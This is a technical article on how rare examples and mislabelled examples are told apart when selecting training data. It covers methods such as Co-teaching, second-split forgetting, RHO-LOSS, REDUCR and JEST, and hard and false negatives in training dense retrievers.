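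A rare case that the filter excludes tends to stay excluded. The network doesn't train on it, so its loss stays high unless the network learns to classify it from other examples. Having two networks select training examples for each other doesn't solve this problem if both learn the same spurious correlation. Both then have a high loss on waterbirds on land, for example, so neither selects them.

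Selecting low-loss examples can also discard rare cases in object detection, where objects are scarce and background is plentiful. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) first adapted Co-teaching by ranking the losses of all candidate boxes together. Training became unstable because both networks could predict "background" everywhere and discard every real object as a labelling error, so that missing the objects no longer added to the loss. They solved this by selecting low-loss boxes separately among objects and background, which kept both in training.

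They then tested this version on the KITTI driving dataset. In one test, they corrupted all the object labels in half of the images. Average precision for moderately difficult cars was 0.385 with ordinary training, 0.342 with standard Co-teaching, which discards whole images, and 0.456 with separate selection. When they corrupted the labels in a quarter of the images, standard Co-teaching instead raised average precision from 0.506 to 0.617.

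Gui and colleagues also recommend selecting examples separately, in their case within each recorded class. Suppose annotators label 40% of lynxes correctly, 30% as cats and 30% as leopards, and label 45% of wolves as dogs. The ideal network has a loss of 0.92 on a correctly labelled lynx and 0.80 on a wolf labelled "dog", so a single cut-off would discard the lynx first. Separate cut-offs avoid this mistake and can protect a rare class, but they don't protect a rare group within a class. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds are on land, so dropping the 5% of waterbirds with the highest loss could remove that entire group.

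### Why rare examples may need memorising

Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a network can often learn something useful from unusual examples. Natural data tend to have a long tail of small subpopulations, such as buses photographed from behind, and many of these appear only once or twice in a training set. A single example is not enough to determine whether it is a meaningless exception or the only representative of a subpopulation that will appear again. A network that discards such examples, or does not memorise them, loses accuracy on every subpopulation that does reappear.

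Failing to memorise one rare example lowers test accuracy very little, but the effect adds up over many examples. Suppose a training set contains one example from each of 1,000 subpopulations, and each subpopulation makes up one in 10,000 test cases. Together they make up 10% of the test set. If memorising each example lets the network classify the related test cases correctly, then not memorising them lowers accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

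Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found evidence that fits this argument. Removing the CIFAR-10 examples that a network had taken longest to learn hurt a newly trained network more than removing the same number at random, so those examples were more useful than average. Feldman's argument does not apply to wrong labels, since memorising a landbird as a waterbird can only harm predictions on similar landbirds.

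### Opposite bets on a high loss

Online hard example mining trains on high-loss examples because the network may have more to learn from them, whereas small-loss selection leaves them out because their labels may be wrong. Any rule that uses only the current loss must give a rare case and a mislabelled one the same weight if both have a loss of 3.0.

Whether it is better to drop high-loss examples or upweight them depends on how many are mislabelled and how many are rare cases, which differs between datasets. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested data that record which of two answers people prefer. Flipping the labels of the 40% of examples with the highest validation loss did not fix the drop in performance that these examples caused, and the paper concludes that label noise was not the main cause. This test is fairly crude, because flipping labels reduces the number of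 errors only if more than half of them are wrong. The result would look much the same if a third of the difficult examples were mislabelled.

### Following an example through training

Tracking each example over many epochs gives more information. The invented numbers below show the probability that a network assigns to the label at four points in training. The margin is the score for the label minus the highest score for any other class, averaged over the four points.

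| Example | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 15 | Epoch 20 | Mean probability | Standard deviation | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −3.6 |

At epoch 5, a rare example and a mislabelled one both have a loss of 3.0. By epoch 20, the network has learned the rare example, but similar examples with correct labels have kept it from fitting the wrong label.

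Dataset cartography, from Swayamdipta and colleagues, plots each example by the mean and standard deviation of this probability. The rare example would fall in the "ambiguous" region, where the probability varies a lot, and the mislabelled one in the "hard" region, where it stays low. The area under the margin, from Pleiss and colleagues, uses the mean margin instead.

Both signals assume that the network learns the rare cases before it fits the wrong labels. If it relies on the background throughout training, a waterbird on land has a low probability at all four points and looks like the mislabelled example. An ambiguous example may also fluctuate as the rare one does.

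Uncertainty alone is less useful than the margin for finding wrong labels. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of a network's predictions, which is high when the network is unsure between classes. Entropy usually fell for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones. But they also show two pictures of moles, one correctly labelled and one wrongly labelled as melanoma, whose entropy curves are almost identical.

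Their solution is to add up the entropy of the network's predictions over all epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. A hard image with a right label tends to start with negative values and end with positive ones, so they partly cancel out. The values for a mislabelled image tend to stay negative. The sum falls most when the network disagrees with the label but is uncertain, because entropy is near zero when the network confidently rejects a label. With two classes, giving the label a probability of 1% subtracts only 0.06, while giving it 40% subtracts 0.67.

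Signals like these are useful only if they describe the example and not just the training run. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested this by fine-tuning two pretrained networks on retinal scans and bird photographs. They measured how quickly the networks forgot each training image, that is, misclassified it after getting it right. The rank correlation of this measure was 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same network and, on the retinal scans, only 0.30 between the two architectures. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the example, partly on the network and partly on chance.

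Daga and Ramu also sampled quickly forgotten images 2.7 to 28 times as often. None of 48 comparisons showed a significant difference from uniform sampling, but with three runs per method, the experiment could detect only accuracy differences of about four points or more.

### Forgetting after a second split

Maini and colleagues look for a signal after the network has already memorised the training data:

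1. Split the data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone.
4. For each example in A, record the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

The network should quickly forget the wrong label of a mislabelled landbird in A, because B contains many similar landbirds with correct labels, and training on them pushes its prediction back towards "landbird". If A contains the only bus photographed from behind, nothing in B pushes against its label, so the network forgets it more slowly. Maini and colleagues prove this for a linear model, assuming that B contains no rare or mislabelled examples and that different groups share no features. If training on B continues indefinitely, the model eventually forgets the rare examples too.

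A test on rare cases used CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20 larger ones. Each large class contained five subclasses, whose sizes fell from 500 images to about 30. The time a network took to learn an example correlated strongly with the size of its subclass, but the time it took to forget the example hardly did, so forgetting time did not single out the rare subclasses. The test included no added wrong labels, so it did not measure how well forgetting time separates mislabelled examples from rare ones when both are present. In a separate artificial dataset containing both, networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly.

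They also changed 10% of the labels and measured how well several signals separated the mislabelled examples from *all* others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes.

| Signal | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total confidence in the label during training | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
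| Number of epochs classified correctly | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Number of times forgotten during training | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Forgetting time on the second half | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Combining learning and forgetting times gave the best result on all three datasets. Among single signals, total confidence, which ranks examples in the same order as cartography's mean confidence, was slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs in which the network classified the example correctly was better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100. Counting how often a network forgot an example worked badly, probably because networks learn wrong labels so late that they have little time left to forget them.

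The method can fail if the learning rate on B is poorly chosen. If the rate is too low, a large network can learn B without forgetting anything, and if it is too high, the network may forget everything. The method can also mistake a rare group for wrong labels. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot first included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky. The network had learned to rely on the background, so training on ordinary horses and aeroplanes pushed its predictions for these images towards the wrong class. The assumption that groups share no features does not hold for these images, or for waterbirds on land. Early-forgotten images are useful for discovering spurious correlations, which is how Maini and colleagues use them, but a filter that deleted them would strengthen those correlations.

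### Agreement with neighbours

Neighbour methods need no record of training. SimiFeat, for example, uses a pretrained model to convert each image into a list of features, finds the images with the most similar features (its neighbours), and flags the image's label if it disagrees with theirs. A mislabelled landbird has mostly landbirds as neighbours, so its label disagrees with most of theirs. A rare case is not flagged if enough of its neighbours belong to its group and share its label.

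The result depends on which examples the model's features place close together. If the features mostly reflect the background, the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land are landbirds on land, and the method flags its correct label as wrong. Even good features can't help when most of the labels in a rare group are wrong, as KNN-RAD's collapse on Waterbirds showed. Li and colleagues add that pretrained features may be too weak in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

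Their 2026 comparison covers several of these signals. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels and flags few correct ones. In the skin and prostate images, they changed 10% of the labels, favouring mistakes that a trained network tends to make. The chest X-rays and CIFAR-100N contain real labelling errors.

| Signal | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue | Chest X-rays | CIFAR-100N |
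|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves fitted to the losses, as in DivideMix | 31.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% | 63.8% |
| Area under the margin | 43.0% | 61.3% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Agreement with neighbours (SimiFeat) | 38.5% | 60.0% | 70.3% | 79.2% |
| Signed entropy | 47.8% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 81.4% |

Margins and signed entropy beat the loss-based split on all four datasets, which supports tracking examples over the course of training. The neighbour-based method did better than margins on CIFAR-100N but worse on the medical images. Signed entropy did best on all four datasets, although Li and colleagues developed it themselves.

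In this test, about 1,000 of the 10,015 skin images in the training set had wrong labels. The best F1 score was 47.8%. If a method with that score flags 1,000 images, about 480 of them have wrong labels and 520 have correct ones. F1 is calculated without regard to lesion type, so we cannot tell from it how many of those 520 images show rare types of lesion.

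## Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

A second network, trained on separate data, can help tell rare examples from mislabelled ones. If this network also has a high loss on an example, other data evidently don't help predict the label, which may be wrong or ambiguous.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, turned this idea into a rule for choosing training examples. Their measure, the reducible holdout loss, is the current network's loss on an example minus that of a network trained on a holdout set (data kept apart from the training set). They call the second term the irreducible loss because it estimates how much loss remains after a network has learned what it can from other examples.

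RHO-LOSS is a form of online batch selection. At each step, the training program draws a large batch at random, scores every example in it and takes a gradient step on only the highest-scoring ones. Online hard example mining does much the same with the current loss as the score, while small-loss selection picks the examples with the lowest loss.

### From holdout loss to a score

Mindermann and colleagues instead start by asking which example would most reduce the loss on the holdout set if the network trained on it next. Answering this directly would mean training a separate copy of the network on each candidate and testing every copy, so they use Bayes' rule to avoid that work.

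Let D be the data that the network has trained on so far, H the labels of the holdout set and y the label of a candidate. Leaving the inputs out of the notation, Bayes' rule gives

p(H | D, y) = p(H | D) × p(y | D, H) / p(y | D)

This step assumes that an input without its label tells the model nothing about the other labels. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

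loss(H | D) − loss(H | D, y) = loss(y | D) − loss(y | D, H)

The left side is the drop in total holdout loss from training on the candidate. The right side is the candidate's loss under a model trained on D, minus its loss under a model trained on both D and H. One extra model can therefore score every candidate.

The equation holds because the two labels are equally informative about each other. Suppose a model gives the candidate's label a probability of 0.4, a single holdout label a probability of 0.5, and both together a probability of 0.3. Learning the candidate's label raises the holdout label's probability from 0.5 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and learning the holdout label raises the candidate's from 0.4 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 1.5, so both losses fall by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

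### Three approximations

The equation holds for exact Bayesian inference, which is not feasible for neural networks. Mindermann and colleagues therefore make three approximations:

1. Ordinary gradient descent replaces exact inference, with one network and one gradient step per batch.
2. The holdout model trains on H alone, and training on D never updates it. Its loss on each example then needs computing only once.
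3. The holdout model is smaller than the main network.

They tested these changes on handwritten digits with 10% label noise and many duplicates. The reference ranking came from five networks that they retrained to convergence after every step. A single network's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this reference, and taking only one gradient step per batch gave 0.76. Fixing the holdout model lowered the correlation to 0.63, and shrinking the model lowered it to 0.51. The decline is partly because networks that select different examples diverge. Even so, the practical rule follows the theoretical one only loosely, so the case for it depends more on experiments than on the derivation.

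The second approximation even improved the results. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the final accuracy was 88.6% with a fixed holdout model and 86.1% with one that kept learning from the selected examples. Suppose the rule selects a mislabelled example. Training on that example lowers the main network's loss on it, so its score falls if the holdout model is fixed. If the holdout model also learns the wrong label, both losses fall, so the difference between them can stay large and the rule may select the example again.

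The full procedure is:

1. Train a small network on the holdout set.
2. Compute its loss on every training example and store the results.
3. At each training step, draw a large batch at random, for example 320 examples, and compute the main network's loss on each.
4. Subtract the stored losses.
5. Take a gradient step on the 32 examples with the largest differences.

A developer without spare data can split the training set in half, train a small network on each half and use each network to score the half it wasn't trained on. With this version, a network reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs, compared with 177 under uniform sampling.

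### Results with noisy labels

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on five image datasets and two text datasets. They also randomly changed 10% of the labels in some datasets and tracked which examples each rule selected. Ranking by loss or by gradient size picked far more wrong labels than uniform sampling did, while RHO-LOSS picked fewer. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), describes the highest-loss examples at this noise level as "overwhelmingly" mislabelled.

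With 10% label noise, a large batch of 320 examples contains about 32 mislabeled ones, and the rule selects 32 examples for training. If the mislabeled examples have the highest losses, they can fill the whole training batch.

The table shows final test accuracy on the image datasets. The third rule uses only the holdout model and selects the examples on which its loss is lowest.

| Dataset | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Lowest holdout-model loss | Uniform | RHO-LOSS |
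|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 61% | 60% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% noise | 28% | 23% | 62% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 42% | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% noise | 4% | 4% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 36% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% noise | 16% | 16% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 64% | 48% | 70% | 72% |

Label noise hardly affected RHO-LOSS but ruined the two rules that favour hard examples. Those rules also did badly on some datasets without added noise, so wrong labels were not their only problem. Selecting by the holdout model's loss alone was not enough either, because it avoids wrong labels but keeps choosing easy examples that the network has already learned.

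Clothing-1M, with its web-scraped labels, comes closest to the intended use. On average across several architectures, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling in 18 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was two percentage points higher. A single holdout model, trained on a tenth of the data and only 62% accurate, was used for 40 training runs with five architectures. A weak holdout model can be good enough because even a strong one can't predict a random labelling error from other data.

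RHO-LOSS may not filter out systematic errors, such as the mislabelled landbird species in Waterbirds. If the holdout set has the same mistake, the holdout model can learn it and will have a low loss on those birds. RHO-LOSS would then treat their wrong labels as worth learning.

### The holdout set decides which rare cases count

The invented dataset from the first section shows how the rule treats rare cases. Suppose a holdout model has a loss of 0.1 on common examples, 1.8 on rare ones and 3.5 on mislabelled ones. Training the holdout model on a second holdout set with many more rare cases lowers its loss on them to 0.3.

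| Kind of example | Number | Current loss | Score, first holdout set | Score, enriched holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,700 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Mislabelled | 200 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the rule selects the top 10% of the whole dataset, it picks all 100 rare examples, 900 common ones and no mislabeled ones. But with the first holdout set, the rare examples score only slightly higher than the common ones. If the holdout model's loss on the rare examples were 2.1 instead of 1.8, their score would be −0.1. They would rank below all 9,700 common examples, and the rule would select none of them.

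A holdout set drawn at random from the training data underrepresents the same groups. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain about six waterbirds on land. A model trained on that tenth would probably rely on the background and have a high loss on this group, so RHO-LOSS would treat these birds much like labelling errors. This is because RHO-LOSS selects examples to reduce the average loss on the holdout set, and small groups have little effect on that average.

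Mindermann and colleagues observed this effect in a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supplied about 80% of the images. Ranking by loss or gradient selected more images from the 80 rare classes than uniform sampling did, while RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer. They count this as a success because those classes were just as rare in the test data and contributed little to average accuracy, but it would be a failure for a developer who cares about the worst group. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help or harm minority groups, and suggest using an unbiased holdout set to specify that all groups matter equally.

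*REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) measured how RHO-LOSS affects the class with the lowest accuracy. The table gives worst-class test accuracy. The task in the QQP dataset is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Uniform | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS | REDUCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 83.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 64.7% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
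| CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 17.6% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 74.6% | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| QQP | 73.2% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| Clothing-1M | 39.2% | 40.4% | 27.8% | 53.9% |

RHO-LOSS improved worst-class accuracy on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, Clothing-1M, which has noisy labels and classes of unequal size, it lowered worst-class accuracy by more than 11 points while raising average accuracy from 69.6% to 71.1%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the worst-class result had a standard deviation of 10 points over five runs. Bankes and colleagues argue that RHO-LOSS can pass over small classes because training on them does little to lower the average loss on the holdout set.

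REDUCR, their own method, changes the rule in three ways:

1. It trains a separate holdout model for each class, with extra weight on that class's examples (ten times the usual weight for the image datasets).
2. It subtracts each of these models' losses from the current loss, sets negative differences to zero and adds up the results, using a weight for each class.
3. After every step, it raises the weights of classes on which the main network has a high holdout loss, much as group DRO raises the weights of groups.

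The first change resembles the enriched holdout set in the invented example, except that it reweights existing examples instead of collecting new ones. REDUCR had the highest worst-class accuracy on all six datasets, and its average accuracy was about the same as RHO-LOSS's or higher. It needs more computation as the number of classes grows, so for CIFAR-100 Bankes and colleagues merged the 100 classes into 20 larger ones. It also protects only whole classes, so a model could still do badly on waterbirds on land if its loss is low on most waterbirds.

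### Curated reference data

If the holdout set determines what the network learns, a developer can choose the set to steer that learning. Several extensions of RHO-LOSS do this by training a "reference model" on carefully selected data.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) apply the rule to single tokens in language-model training. They first tracked token losses while a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell markedly for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. Training on the highest-loss tokens would favour the 11%, many of which may be impossible to predict.

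The method subtracts each token's loss under a reference model from its loss under the current model, then trains on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the largest differences. The other tokens remain in the text as context but don't contribute to the loss. The reference model had been trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some of it synthetic. Average accuracy on nine mathematical benchmarks was 38.1% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same web text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

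The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the ordinary models never had access to the curated data, even indirectly. In a further test, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web text itself, and the best improvement was only 3.3 points. This version scored tokens by the reference model's loss and uncertainty instead of the difference in losses, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests much of the larger gain came from the curated data.

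*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of curation more directly. The researchers trained models to match images with their captions. In this training, the loss on one pair depends on the other pairs in the batch, so scoring pairs separately can miss useful combinations. Their method, JEST, fills a batch in 16 rounds. In each round, it scores the remaining pairs given those already in the batch, then draws more, favouring those with high scores. At its most selective setting, it chose 32,768 pairs from 327,680.

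Evans and colleagues varied how strictly they filtered the reference data. JEST improved on uniform sampling by 0.3% with weak filtering, 1.5% with moderate filtering and 2.7% with strict filtering. Stricter filtering left less data and produced weaker reference models, but these models were better at guiding selection. The content of the reference data therefore mattered more than the reference model's performance. They list JEST's reliance on small, well-curated datasets as its main limitation.

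Neither paper measured accuracy on rare groups. Their reference data favoured clean, relevant examples, and a filter for typical, well-described images could easily remove unusual ones. To use these methods for rare groups, a developer would need reference data in which those groups are well represented.

The same score has also been used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. Such systems often store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. A common rule is to replay those with the largest errors, but *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) proposes ranking them by reducible loss instead.

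### Counting the compute

RHO-LOSS needs fewer training steps than uniform sampling, but each step takes more compute. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) counts a forward pass of the main model over both the large batch and the selected examples, and a forward pass of the holdout model over the large batch. Storing the holdout losses avoids repeating the holdout model's pass. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a full training pass. If the holdout losses are stored and the rule selects one example in ten, scoring the large batch takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training on the selected examples, so a step takes about 4.3 times as much as under uniform sampling.

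The method must cut the number of steps by more than this factor to save compute. Mindermann and colleagues report that it used 2.7 times less compute on Clothing-1M, including the compute for training the holdout model. On clean CIFAR-10, it reached 80% accuracy in 39 epochs, compared with 79 for uniform sampling. That reduction was too small, and total compute would have roughly doubled. Mindermann and colleagues argue that extra machines can score examples in parallel, which shortens training even if total compute does not fall.

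Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested RHO-LOSS on a fixed computing-time budget. They pretrained a 120-million-parameter BERT-style language model for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card. The learning rate always reached its final value at the end of the budget, so they never compared a finished model with a half-trained one. They also tested selective backprop, which favours high-loss examples. GLUE is a set of language tasks on which higher scores are better.

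| Measure | Uniform | Selective backprop | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 24 hours | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| GLUE score, 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| GLUE score, 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| Validation loss, 12 hours, free selection | 2.21 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| GLUE score, 12 hours, free selection | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

Uniform sampling was better than both methods in the first three rows, although the difference in GLUE scores after 24 hours is within the variation between runs. RHO-LOSS even had an advantage in this comparison, because Kaddour and colleagues did not count training the holdout model or running it over the training data towards its budget. They reasoned that a developer could spread this work over many runs.

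The last two rows are more damaging because selection used none of the compute budget and every method took the same number of training steps. RHO-LOSS reached a slightly better validation loss than uniform sampling but a worse GLUE score. The compute needed for selection therefore can't be the only reason the gains disappeared.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict with the Clothing-1M results. Many Clothing-1M labels were wrong, and the uniform baseline trained on the same images up to 50 times, so skipping wrong labels and familiar images could save a lot of training. Kaddour and colleagues trained for less than one epoch on web text. They also selected whole sequences of 128 tokens, and a sequence's average loss can hide which tokens are learnable. Lin and colleagues avoid this by selecting single tokens. The holdout data in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments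 were also ordinary held-out text, so selection could not steer the model towards better data.

JEST kept its advantage when Evans and colleagues counted the compute used for scoring. A version that scores images at low resolution adds only 10% to the compute per step. After training on 4 billion examples, a model trained with this version slightly exceeded the average performance of a standard model trained on 40 billion, with 11% of the compute. The 11% excludes the compute used to train the reference model and score the data with it. Evans and colleagues trained reference models on up to 3 billion examples, so the omitted compute could be substantial for a single training run.

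## Hard negatives and false negatives in contrastive and retrieval training

The models in the JEST experiments learned to match images with captions by contrastive training. This training requires only pairs that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, or a question and a passage that answers it. The first item in each pair is the query and the second is its match. The training program treats other items as non-matches, or negatives, usually without anyone checking them, and the model learns to score the match above the negatives.

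Dense retrievers, which find passages for search engines and question-answering systems, learn through contrastive training. A dense retriever converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores a passage by how similar its embedding is to the query's. A hard negative is a passage treated as a non-match that the model scores as similar to the query. A false negative is a passage treated as a non-match that actually matches. Retrievers learn more from hard negatives than from easy ones, but many of the hardest negatives are false negatives.

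### The weights inside the loss

The usual loss is InfoNCE, which Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, describe as the common choice for dense retrievers. Let s⁺ be the match's score and s₁, s₂ and so on the scores of the negatives. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Z ], where Z = exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

This loss is cross-entropy for a multiple-choice question in which the match is the right answer. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. Negative j has probability pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ)/Z, called its softmax share.

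The gradient shows how much each negative counts. Expanding the logarithm gives L = −s⁺/τ + log Z. Only log Z depends on sⱼ, and its derivative is

dL/dsⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ)/(τZ) = pⱼ/τ

Training therefore pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its softmax share. The loss upweights hard negatives without a separate weighting rule, much as tilted ERM upweights examples with high losses. The ratio of the gradients for two negatives with scores s₁ and s₂ is exp((s₁ − s₂)/τ), so a lower temperature concentrates training on the hardest negatives.

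Suppose the match has a score of 0.8 and three negatives have scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The table gives each negative's share of the total downward push.

| Negative's score | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.2% |

These weights apply only to negatives that are in the batch. The negatives that take the least computation to get are the matches for the other queries in the batch. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained retrievers on MS MARCO, a dataset of about 500,000 search-engine questions and 8.8 million passages. Sharing embeddings among eight graphics cards raised the number of negatives per question from 511 to 4,095. But if 20 passages in the collection are easy to confuse with the right answer, 4,095 random draws include one of them only about once in 100 steps.

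The larger pool raised the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 32.4 to 33.3. MRR is the average score across questions, multiplied here by 100. A question scores 1 if its first labelled match is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

### Semi-hard negatives

Choosing the hardest negatives can make training collapse. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin describe this problem in *FaceNet* (2015), a paper on face recognition. Their network learns from triplets, each with two photographs of one person and one photograph of someone else. If d⁺ is the squared distance between the embeddings of the matching photographs and d⁻ the squared distance from the first photograph to the negative, the loss is

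max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.2 farther away than the match. If the match is at a distance of 0.5, a negative at 0.3 has a loss of 0.4, one at 0.6 has a loss of 0.1, and one at 0.9 has no loss.

If the network mapped every photograph to the same point, all distances would be zero and every triplet would have a loss of 0.2. The network would be useless for recognising faces, but its loss on the negative at 0.3 would halve to 0.2. Any negative closer than the match has a loss above 0.2, so a network trained only on such negatives can lower its loss by collapsing in this way.

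Schroff and colleagues therefore chose semi-hard negatives, such as the one at 0.6, which are farther away than the match, but by less than the margin. Their losses are between 0 and 0.2, so a collapse would raise the loss on all of them. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) also relies on semi-hard negatives. Mining them took less computation because searching one random part of the data found enough of them.

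### Searching the whole collection

Retrieval systems can mine hard negatives from a much larger pool than the batch. The simplest way is to run a keyword search for each question and take the top passages not labelled as matches. Each search runs only once, before training starts, but the passages it finds share words with the question, so the retriever is trained on few confusing passages that use different words.

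ANCE (2020) finds hard negatives with the retriever it is training. At intervals, it embeds every passage with a recent copy of the model, searches the collection for each question, and uses the top unlabelled passages as negatives. These are the passages the retriever would wrongly show to a user, so training resembles actual use more closely. Each refresh takes a lot of compute because it has to process every passage again.

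Wischounig and colleagues summarise the progress on MS MARCO as a rise in MRR from 26.1 with in-batch negatives to 29.9 with keyword negatives and 33.0 with ANCE. The in-batch result depends heavily on the training setup, however. Qu and colleagues reached 32.4 with in-batch negatives alone, using a different pretrained model and batches of 512.

*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) reports a smaller gain with new hard negatives drawn from the model in every epoch. In one comparison, its system placed the right answer among the top 64 candidates in 84.9% of cases, compared with 82.1% for an earlier system trained on a mixture of random and hard negatives.

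### Unlabelled matches

Hard-negative mining treats unlabelled passages as non-matches. In MS MARCO, annotators looked at only a few passages per question and labelled an average of 1.1 as matches. Many of the other 8.8 million passages repeat the same facts.

Qu and colleagues checked the top unlabelled passages for 100 questions by hand and judged about 70% to be matches or highly relevant. One question was what the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon is called. The answer, the Thompson test, is in both the labelled match and the top unlabelled passage, but mining would select the unlabelled passage as a negative. Later papers often cite the 70% as the share of false negatives among top passages, but it comes from a small sample and includes highly relevant passages that may not answer the question.

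Training on such passages gave worse results than using no mined negatives. When Qu and colleagues added unfiltered hard negatives, MRR fell from 33.3 to 26.0. The gradient helps explain the size of the drop, because the loss pushes an unlabelled match's score down harder when the retriever scores it higher. If the negative with a score of 0.7 in the earlier example is really a match, it receives 88% of the downward push at τ = 0.1.

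Better mining of hard negatives produces more false negatives. Suppose a question has ten matches in the collection, but only one is labelled. A random negative is one of the other nine about once in a million draws. If a keyword search puts four of them among its top 20 unlabelled passages, 20% of the mined negatives are false. A perfect retriever would rank all ten matches first, so its nine hardest "negatives" would all be false.

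In *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation*, Yuksel, Rau and Kamps (2025) adapted a retriever to new subjects and used a stronger model to score its top 100 passages for relevance. The adapted retriever's "negatives" were more relevant to the queries than those from the retrievers that had supplied the original negatives. The scores alone don't show how many of these passages were actually matches and how many were just more confusing non-matches.

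### Correcting the loss for false negatives

One response is to estimate how much false negatives add to the loss and subtract it, as Chuang and colleagues do in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020). Let π be the probability that a random item is a match. If A is the average of exp(s/τ) over random items, A⁺ the average over matches and A⁻ the average over true non-matches, then

A = πA⁺ + (1 − π)A⁻, so A⁻ = (A − πA⁺)/(1 − π)

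The training program can measure A from the assumed negatives and estimate A⁺ from the known matches. With π = 0.1, A⁺ = 20 and A = 3.8, the formula gives A⁻ = 2. The matches were only a tenth of the items but supplied more than half of the average. The debiased loss uses A⁻ in place of A, with a lower limit that keeps the estimate positive.

In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2021), Robinson and colleagues give each negative an extra weight proportional to exp(βs/τ), where β is a hardness setting, and combine these weights with the debiasing correction. At τ = 0.5 and β = 1, the hardest of the three negatives in the earlier example would contribute 65% of the negatives' total in the loss, up from 51%.

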